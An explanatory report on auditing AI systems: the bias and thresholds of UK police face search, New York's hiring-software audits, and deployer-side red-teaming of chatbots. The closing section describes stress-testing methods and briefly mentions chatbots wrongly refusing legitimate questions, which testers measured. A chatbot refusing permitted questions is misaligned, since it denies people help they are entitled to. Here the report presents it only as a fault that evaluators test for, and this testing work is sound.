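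The measure for those other searches is the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

FPIR = searches that return a candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

The false positive identification rate equals one minus specificity, if each search for a person absent from the database counts as a non-case. It counts each search once, even if the search returns five wrong faces. For people who are in the database, the corresponding measure is the true positive identification rate, a form of sensitivity. It is the share of those searches that return the right person.

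Converted into counts per 1,000 searches, the overall results were:

| Threshold | Right person returned, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Wrong person returned, per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 finds another 71 people per 1,000 but adds 27 false positives. Lowering it below 0.8 finds very few more people and produces many more false positives.

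### Who gets the false matches

The average of 27 conceals large differences between groups. These are the false positives per 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database:

| Person in the probe | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 0.4 | 116 |
| Asian | 0 | 40 | 437 |
| Black | 0 | 55 | 510 |
| White women | 0 | 1 | 149 |
| Black women | 0 | 99 | 716 |
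| Black men | 0 | 4 | 268 |

At 0.8, the rates are 0.04% for white, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black subjects. The Black rate comes almost entirely from women, whose rate is 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate is also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

A false positive can make a suspect of the stranger whose custody photograph comes up. It does no direct harm to the person in the probe, whom the police have not identified. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so a high false positive rate for Black women mainly puts other Black women at risk.

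How many people in each group the system wrongly matches also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the mix of people in the probes matched arrest figures. Black women make up about 1% of arrests among the groups it studied, but would still account for 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list. White men make up 69% of those arrests and would account for 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is a fair point about the totals, but it does not reduce the extra risk to a Black woman already in the database.

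The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The test included only 60 Black women, and several photographs of one person are not independent evidence. The standard error of the 9.9% rate is 2.6 percentage points, so a rough 95% range is 5% to 15%. The white rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error, which suggests that its false positives came from a single volunteer. Ratios between groups are even less reliable. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women, but at 0.7 they had about five times as many, because the white rate was no longer close to zero. The evidence that a difference exists is much stronger, with p-values below 0.001 for ethnicity overall and for the gap between Black women and Black men.

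### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The laboratory writes the false positive rate as FPIR(N, T), where N is the number of images and T is the threshold, because the rate depends on both. The real database has more than 100 times as many images as the test one, and each is another chance for a stranger to look similar enough. The test result of 27 false positives per 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.8 therefore can't be taken as the rate forces get.

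A simplified model gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that every comparison with a stranger has the same small probability *p* of scoring above the threshold, independently of all the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is then:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

A rate of 2.7% with 180,000 images implies that *p* is about 1 in 6.6 million. With 19 million images, the same *p* gives a rate of 94%, so nearly every search for a person not in the database would return somebody.

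Real searches differ from this model. According to NPCC documents from 2024, only 56% of searches returned any possible match, correct or incorrect, at the threshold then in use. The model's assumption that comparisons are independent is also too simple, because some faces resemble many others and the database can hold several pictures of one person. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred security-camera image can produce quite different scores, both for the right person and for strangers, and the laboratory warns that a threshold may need adjusting for image quality.

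The real database also has a different mix of people from the test. If its demographics resemble those of arrests, it has around 190,000 images of Black women, about six times as many as the test, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. False positives would rise for everyone, but probably by a larger factor for white men, so the ratio between the groups would shrink. This inference is rough because the images go back further than the arrest figures.

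Even the absence of false positives at 0.9 does not carry over to a larger database. If the true false-positive rate in the test had been one in 2,000, there would still have been about a one in seven chance of seeing none in 3,914 searches. A rate that small could become noticeable in a database 100 times larger. The Home Office could measure the real rates by searching the full database for volunteers who have never been arrested, preferably using some poor photographs.

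### A higher threshold for one month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. In December 2025, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, described internal NPCC documents on the chiefs' response. It found that the NPCC first ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

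Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups. The tests also found that the 2021 upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches as the old version, which may explain why forces valued it so highly.

The forces made an operational case. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% cuts the number of searches that give officers something to follow up from 14,000 to about 3,500. The NPCC documents record complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". A missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified, and forces could argue that a false match does little harm if an officer checks and rejects it.

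Pete Fussey, a professor who has independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told the journalists that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He doubted that the argument would survive in court. He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time, so a longer list of candidates is not necessarily more useful.

Who was right depends largely on how many of the lost matches were correct. The percentages alone don't show this, but the test allows a rough estimate, assuming that the higher threshold was 0.9, that real photographs were as good as the volunteers', and that every match at 0.9 was correct. At the higher threshold, 140 out of 1,000 searches returned a match. A threshold of 0.9 finds 91.9% of the people who are in the database, so about 152 of the people searched for must have been in it. The lower threshold would have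 found about 151 of them, but it returned matches in 560 searches. Raising the threshold would therefore have removed the matches from about 409 searches that returned only wrong faces, and lost only about 11 correct matches.

Those assumptions favour the critics. The right person scores lower in a bad photograph, and may fall below a threshold they would pass in a good one. If searches at the higher threshold found only half as many of the right people as searches at the lower one, the forces would have lost 140 correct matches per 1,000 searches, along with 280 false ones. That would be a serious loss. The NPCC could have found out which was happening by following up a sample of the matches that disappeared, including those that officers had already confirmed or ruled out.

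In the laboratory's test, an intermediate threshold of 0.85 still returned the right person in 97.4% of searches, while false positives fell from 27 to 2 per 1,000 overall and from 99 to 12 for Black women. The larger database would change those numbers, but the forces would have learned much more by trying several thresholds on real searches than by switching from one to another and back.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. The Home Office does say that, at the "operational setting", the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of the test searches where that person was in the database. The setting therefore cannot be 0.85 or 0.9, because the algorithm's success rate in the laboratory's tests was 97.4% at 0.85 and 91.9% at 0.9. It is probably about 0.8 or lower, in the range where the differences between groups were large.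 The Home Office nevertheless said the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances".

### Fourteen months before the regulator knew

Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024, according to the government's account in *Police*, a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October for publication. The Home Office published it on 4 December, the day it opened a consultation on new laws for face recognition.

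The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. For about fourteen months after police chiefs were briefed, the regulator could not question the decision to return to the lower threshold because it did not know about the bias.

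The ICO has since audited police use of face recognition. It found better compliance for live cameras than for searches of stored images, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports. Among other things, it asked forces to keep clear records of the personal information they use and to check their systems for accuracy and bias.

### Whether officers catch the mistakes

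The Home Office's main defence is that an operator and an investigating officer must both check every match, and nobody may act on the algorithm's result alone. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these rules. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, not whether the human checks work.

The algorithm picks out the most similar faces among millions, so the wrong candidates are likely to resemble the person in the picture. This makes them harder to rule out than random strangers would be. An operator who has a blurred probe image and knows that the computer has suggested a match might easily accept a lookalike.

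In AI incident terms, the laboratory's test found a hazard but could not show whether anyone had been harmed. According to the NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025. But a force can report only the mistakes it recognises, and nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match. Being questioned as a suspect can be harmful even without an arrest.

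The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, to examine the use of these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 findings. In some cases officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them sufficiently. This weakens the Home Office's defence considerably, although it is unclear from "some cases" how often this happened.

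The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. These problems make each other worse, because each photograph that should have been deleted adds a person whom a search can wrongly flag.

According to CaraComp, police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure was 56% before the threshold went up in 2024. Police may have changed the setting again or submitted better pictures, or the two figures may cover different systems. Without a published threshold and a count of correct matches, outsiders cannot tell whether the search has improved or simply returns more faces.

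### New law and a new algorithm

The government set out its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific legal powers and obligations for police who use these technologies, and a single oversight body that can enforce standards. Police technologies would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). In extreme cases the oversight body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. A separate code would cover businesses that use face recognition against crime, as the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid once did.

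This would make the duty in *Bridges* much more concrete, because forces could no longer argue about whether a test was necessary. But in this case the police already had an independent test, and the dispute was over how to act on the result. The announcement does not explain who would choose the threshold, or whether police would have to tell the watchdog when they find a bias or withdraw a measure meant to reduce it.

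William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, supports the plans but wants more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a particular technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. The answers may come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament in mid-November.

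Police are also still waiting for the replacement algorithm. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought it and expected it to enter use in 2026. The expected date is now 2027, so forces will have used the existing algorithm for more than two years after their chiefs learned of its bias.

The Home Office now describes the replacement as "without bias". It earlier said, more carefully, that police could use the new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance. The existing algorithm partly meets that description too. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false positives between groups, even though the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. A better algorithm may well let police find more of the right people at such a setting, but they would still have to choose that setting and keep it if the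 number of possible matches falls.

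## New York City's required audits of hiring software

The Home Office chose to test its face search for bias, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits for some hiring software. A company that uses such software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023.

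These duties fall on the employer, even if it bought the software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the vendor is not responsible for the audit. Employers usually can't see how a vendor's model scores a CV, but they know who applied, what the software recommended and who got an interview. The audit needs only those records and the applicants' sex and race.

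### Which software counts

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software meets that test only if the employer does one of three things:

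- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

The law therefore doesn't cover an employer whose recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight. Outsiders can't easily check an employer's claim that its recruiters do this, because the weighing happens inside the company, and perhaps only in a recruiter's head.

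The audit requirement applies only to jobs located at a New York City office at least part of the time, or remote jobs attached to one. It covers early screening as well as the final decision. It does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. If a vendor's software invited mostly men to apply, the required audit would therefore not detect it.

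Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. The notice must say which qualifications or characteristics the software will assess and explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision by describing it as a right to "opt out".

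### The impact ratio

The main number in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules include an example in which a vendor pools records from several employers that use its software to screen CVs. The software selected 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%. White applicants had the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84.

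Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined ratios can show gaps that don't appear in the separate ones. In the same example, the gap between women and men is small, with a ratio of 0.98 for women. But Black men have a ratio of 0.81 compared with white men, lower than the 0.84 for Black applicants as a whole.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. The lowest ratio in the example is 0.79, for Native American women. The software selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate and justify the exclusion.

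Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer must publish the result but, according to the department's guidance, the law does not require any specific action in response. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 could keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other anti-discrimination laws. British police had similar freedom after *Bridges*.

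A low ratio does not prove that the software is at fault, since the applicants in one group may have had more relevant experience. The audit compares outcomes between groups but cannot show who deserved to be selected, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

### What a good ratio can hide

The impact ratio will not reveal software that gives meaningless scores to everyone, regardless of race or sex. Software that selected applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, so it would do very well in the audit despite being useless for hiring. Some real products may not be much better. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering every question in German. The app gave her 6 out of 9 for her English.

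The same is true of any error that affects all groups equally. Suppose the software in the city's example began to misread a common file format and wrongly rejected half of the people it would otherwise have selected. The selection rates would fall to 25.8% for white applicants and 21.8% for Black applicants, but the ratio would still be 0.84. The employer might notice that it had fewer candidates to interview, but it could not detect the problem from the ratio.

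The required categories also leave out age and disability. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a case with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had accused it of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Comparing men with women might have revealed some of this, since the alleged cutoff was lower for women, but probably only if many applicants were in their late fifties. If an automated interview misreads a disabled applicant's speech or typing, the problem is even harder to find in the data, because the audit does not record disability.

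For software that scores applicants instead of selecting them, the audit uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. But employers often interview only the highest scorers, and the scoring rate can miss a disparity among them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. The city's requirements are only a minimum, so an employer can detect this disparity by asking the auditor to calculate the ratio at its actual cutoff as well.

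The rules require a new audit after a year, whether or not the software has changed, so if the vendor updates its model the week after an audit, the employer could use the new version for most of a year before anyone has to check it.

### Employers with too few applicants

A small company might hire five people a year, which gives an auditor very little to work with. Many employers also don't ask applicants about race or sex, and the city does not let auditors fill the gap by guessing, for instance from names. The audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the software, but the rules allow some substitutes:

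- An employer that has never used the software may rely on an audit of other employers' records, or on test data.
- An employer that already uses it may rely on records pooled from several employers, but only if it gave the auditor its own records too.
- An employer whose own records are too few for a statistically significant audit may also use test data. The published summary must then explain why, and where the data came from.

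The department has not defined "statistically significant", so the auditor decides how many records are enough. An employer with plenty of records from three years of hiring can't use test data, but it can still pool its records with those of other companies. The companies do not need to have hired for similar jobs, so a hospital's nurses and a bank's programmers can appear in the same calculation.

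Pooling employers' data makes the sample larger, but it can hide a fault at one employer. In this invented example, ten employers use the same software, and only one has set it to mark down gaps in employment, which hurts women who took time off to raise children.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company with the setting | 40 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 0.40 |
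| The nine others | 1,800 of 4,500 | 1,800 of 4,500 | 1.00 |
| All ten together | 1,840 of 4,600 | 1,816 of 4,600 | 0.99 |

All ten companies could publish the ratio of 0.99, including the one whose software selects women less than half as often as men.

Pooling data can also produce a gap between men and women that doesn't exist at any single company. Suppose one employer has 800 male and 200 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 200 male and 800 female applicants and selects a tenth of each group. Together they select 42% of the men and 18% of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

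The obvious remedy is for an employer that relies on a pooled audit to calculate the ratio from its own records as well. It can do this in a spreadsheet, without access to the model. In the company with the setting, 200 applicants are enough to show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the company had only 25 male and 25 female applicants and selected 10 men and 4 women, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. That would be weak evidence of bias, but enough reason to check the settings.

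### Few published audits and few checks

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, soon after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may have been exempt, either because they did not use such software or because they had decided that their recruiters' judgement counted for more than the score. Employers make that decision themselves and do not have to publish it, so outsiders cannot distinguish an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

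Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported a similar result that September. A crowdsourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had since taken them down. The count depends on how thoroughly people search. At least 116 audits had become public by early November 2024, but that is still few for a city with so many large employers.

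The department told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints about the law. This is poor evidence that employers were complying, because rejected applicants rarely know what software was involved or how much weight its score carried. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, who checks how public bodies do their work, found that applicants who did want to complain may also have struggled to reach the right office.

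The Comptroller's staff reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which comes from a consultancy that sells the audits the law requires.

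The Comptroller also repeated some of the department's checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, or the way the company had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the statistics.

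Those 17 are potential violations, not rulings, and one company may account for several. The bigger limitation is that the 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so checking them can reveal bad audits but not missing ones.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These were arguably the most useful recommendations, because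 the people the law protects are badly placed to complain.

That reply came before Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. The law's basic requirements are unchanged, but WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine wants to apply existing laws to AI more forcefully. The department will still have to divide its attention between hiring software and other issues, including hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

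### When the vendor pays the auditor

The city lets a vendor hire an independent auditor and give all its customers the same report. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, can't work for the vendor or an employer that uses it, and can't have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules don't mention the audit fee, but the city evidently doesn't think it disqualifies an auditor, since it explicitly lets vendors commission audits.

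The fee gives the auditor a reason to please the vendor. The audit recurs every year, and a vendor whose customers have to publish an embarrassing ratio may choose another auditor next time. There is little room for favours in the arithmetic, because anyone with the records can repeat it, but there is more in the choice of records. The law does not specify which period or region the data must cover, although the summary should explain any limits. A vendor could also respond to a bad result by commissioning another audit with different data, since employers have to publish only the most recent one.

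American cloud computing has used a similar arrangement for longer. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from reporting by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, on how the US government checks the security of cloud services. The government relies on outside assessors that it considers independent, but the companies they assess hire and pay them. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had hired one firm, Kratos, both to guide it through its first federal approvals and to carry out the annual assessments that followed.

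According to ProPublica, the federal cloud programme approved a Microsoft product for sensitive government data despite years of concerns about its security. This doesn't prove that the assessors were lenient because of who paid them, and officials had other reasons to approve a product that agencies wanted. New York's oversight still compares poorly with that of the federal programme, whose government evaluators review products themselves and raised doubts about this one. New York does not approve auditors, and its enforcement staff found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17.

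There is still a good case for letting vendors commission audits. A vendor often holds records from hundreds of customers, more than any single employer could obtain, and the larger sample allows meaningful ratios for smaller groups. One audit for everyone also costs much less than one for each customer, and a small business that had to pay for its own might claim to be exempt. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which outside auditors may lack access to important data, while internal ones may have conflicts of interest. An auditor hired by the vendor can have an insider's access and some of an outsider's independence, if it is willing to risk losing the client.

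The conflict would matter less if the vendor had less control over the audit. Customers could jointly choose the auditor and share the fee, or the city could assign one from an approved list. The vendor could also be required to supply all its records for the year and publish every audit it commissions. An employer can already protect itself to some extent by asking the vendor which customers' records the audit used and what the ratio was for the employer's own applicants.

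### What Mobley v. Workday could reveal

A lawsuit in California tests whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which makes software that thousands of employers use to handle job applications. Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that employers rejected him every time. He claims that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. New York's audits cover race but not age or disability.

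In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers by doing part of their screening. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and had been denied a recommendation. She ruled on whether their claims were similar enough to proceed together, not on whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

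The case could produce evidence that no New York audit has to contain. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. Mobley's lawyers could ask for recommendations broken down by age, the vendor's internal tests, and records of how the software changed. They could also find out whether a graduation date or a long career history lowers a score, which would explain a difference between age groups as well as measure it. Comparing employers might show whether a problem lies in the shared model or in the settings some of them chose.

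Some of this will be hard to obtain because employers hold part of the records and many applications don't state the applicant's age. Companies routinely ask courts to keep technical documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees any of them.

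## Red teaming a purchased chatbot

New York's audits of hiring software can work from a spreadsheet because each applicant is either selected or not. A chatbot produces free text, and an answer can be false, biased or dangerous without any recorded outcome to count. An organisation that wants to know how its chatbot fails therefore has to write its own questions and judge the answers. Two programmes tested chatbots this way from the deployer's side, one in the US military's health system and one in Singapore.

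### Military clinicians test three models

In autumn 2024 the US Defense Department asked clinicians and healthcare analysts to look for faults in three popular large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The department was considering using such models to summarise clinical notes and answer medical questions. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sponsored the exercise, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, ran it.

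OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, a copy of the department's January 2025 announcement, reports over 200 participants and over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) adds details from a spokesperson. The participants were volunteers who used fictional cases instead of patients' records and were told to simulate real situations, such as summarising a record or seeking clinical advice. Some findings involved demographic bias. The spokesperson would not name the models, and said the organisers had masked the models' identities to prevent bias.

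The 800 findings are hard to interpret. The department did not explain how it scored answers, whether a second person confirmed each finding, or how the three models compared. It also did not give the total number of conversations, so the rate of problems is unknown. If each finding came from a different conversation, the rate would be about a fifth if participants held 20 conversations each, and 4% if they held 100.

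The department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, and the CDAO was writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. A senior health official said in the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) that the findings would be crucial in shaping policy. Ten months later, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) still described the study as unpublished. In May 2026 the CDAO's *AI Assurance* web page showed only "Coming Soon". The department may well be using the findings, but hospitals outside it can't learn much from them.

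### Seventeen applications in Singapore

The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications based on language models. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), nine of the applications were in full use, seven had a limited group of users and one was still in testing. Five of the 17 applications served customers or the public.

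The foundation calls all 17 organisations deployers, but five of them are also builders because they intended their products for other companies. These five include the makers of a hiring tool and an anti-money-laundering assistant.

Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. These are some of the choices:

| Organisation | Application | Risk | What the tester measured |
|---|---|---|---|
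| Changi Airport | Chatbot for travellers | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused questions that it should have answered |
| Synapxe | Public health chatbot | Unsafe content | How well it blocked requests outside its policy |
| Standard Chartered | Drafts of emails to wealthy clients | Inaccuracy and inconsistency | Invented or contradictory statements, and similarity between drafts from the same inputs |
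| Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether names, dates and amounts were present and correct |
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, race and both combined |

Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Many of the pairs needed a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. The most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding or creating suitable test data.

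The foundation did not ask to see the results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it means the pilot produced no failure rates and no public evidence of whether the tests caught anything serious. The pilot is still a good source on how organisations test their applications.

Singapore has since done more with its pilot than the Defense Department is known to have done with its exercise. In January 2026 IMDA published a testing guide based partly on the pilot. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the follow-up programme has supported tests of 30 applications, and that the government has announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms.

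### Writing the test cases

Testers start by identifying the harms that could arise from the chatbot's intended use. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot for staff. If it summarises patients' histories, it may leave out a condition or invent one. If it advises on how urgently patients need care, it may misjudge their symptoms or systematically recommend less care for some groups. Testers then consider how severe and how likely each harm is. An application needs more testing if its answers reach thousands of people unchecked than if a specialist edits its drafts.

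The list of behaviours to test for should include unhelpful ones as well as dangerous ones. A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful answers, so Changi Airport's tester also counted wrong refusals. A public body's list might include bad legal advice, like the advice New York City's chatbot gave to businesses.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that this thinking should begin before anyone commits to a system. A mixed team of technical and non-technical staff would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and what the organisation could never allow the system to do. This advice is especially good for buyers, who can still choose another product at that stage.

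People who know the work then write the test cases. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an event where each table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. The clinicians contributed realistic medical scenarios, some ethically difficult, and the computer scientists knew how to test a model's limits. The organisers prepared clinical notes in advance so that participants could ask complicated questions without inventing a patient each time.

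Experts' time is scarce, so several testers in the pilot used language models to write more test cases. Guardrails AI worked with Changi Airport to invent typical travellers, then generated large numbers of questions they might ask. Another tester, Verify AI, generated questions for an insurer's road safety chatbot from the document the chatbot draws on. These questions all have answers in the document and probably use its vocabulary. But real drivers will also ask about things the document leaves out, and a chatbot is most likely to make up answers to those questions.

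IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one. Public benchmarks can help detect general problems such as toxic language, but they can't test whether a chatbot's answers match a hospital's own guidelines.

### Testing the whole application

The Defense Department's exercise compared models, but a finished product adds its own instructions, filters and documents to a model, and any of these can introduce or prevent a fault. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, therefore recommends testing the product through the same access its users have, with the same tools and filters. The test copy should be isolated so that, for example, a test refund doesn't pay out real money.

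Testers can learn more if they can also see the steps in between. Changi General Hospital's application extracts key facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up checks according to a standard guideline. Its tester, SoftServe, compared the final output with a doctor's answer, but also added two intermediate tests:

1. It compared the extracted facts with a doctor's own list of the facts.
2. It put those facts through the guideline's decision tree, using ordinary code, to find out which recommendation should follow.

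Suppose a report describes three polyps, the application extracts two, and the guideline recommends the same follow-up for either number. The recommendation is right, so a test of the final output might pass. An intermediate test of the extracted facts would catch the mistake before it affected a patient for whom the number mattered. If the extracted facts are correct but the recommendation is wrong, the fault must lie in a later step.

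This requires grey-box access, which testers did not always get. In four of the pilot's cases, they could not trace the application's intermediate steps in enough detail, and in five, confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered them.

### Asking the same question again

Because a chatbot's answers vary, a question might produce a dangerous answer in only one run out of ten. A tester who asks it once would have a 90% chance of missing the problem. Asking it ten times would reduce that chance to 35%, and asking it 30 times to 4%. IMDA advises repeating at least a representative part of the test. It also advises varying the wording and adding spelling mistakes, since users will do both.

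The test of Standard Chartered's email drafts measured how similar the drafts were when the inputs were the same. Nearly identical drafts can all contain the same false statement, so the tester had to check accuracy separately.

### Checking a model that grades answers

Asking thirty questions ten times each produces 300 answers to grade. Ordinary code can check whether a date is correct. Experts are the most reliable graders for anything that needs judgement, but they are slow and expensive. In 13 or 14 of the 17 pilot cases (the report gives both figures), testers used another language model as a grader, usually alongside people.

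The grader needs exact criteria. "Faithful to the record" could mean that the record supports everything in a summary, or only that nothing in the summary contradicts the record. If the record doesn't mention allergies, a summary that includes "no known allergies" fails under the first meaning but passes under the second. Experts should also specify which errors are serious enough to fail a summary outright, because a grader that weighs every fact equally could give a good mark to a summary with one such error.

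To check the grading model, experts mark a random sample of the answers it graded, without seeing its marks. Ideally two experts mark each answer independently to show where they disagree, because the model can hardly be expected to match them there. The sample has to include answers the model passed, because experts who review only flagged answers won't find the bad ones it missed.

In an invented example, doctors mark 300 answers and judge 30 unsafe. The grader flags 24 of those 30 and 9 of the 270 safe answers, so it agrees with the doctors on 285 answers, or 95%. That is only five percentage points better than a grader that passed every answer, which would agree on 90%. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning it misses one unsafe answer in five, and its specificity is 96.7%.

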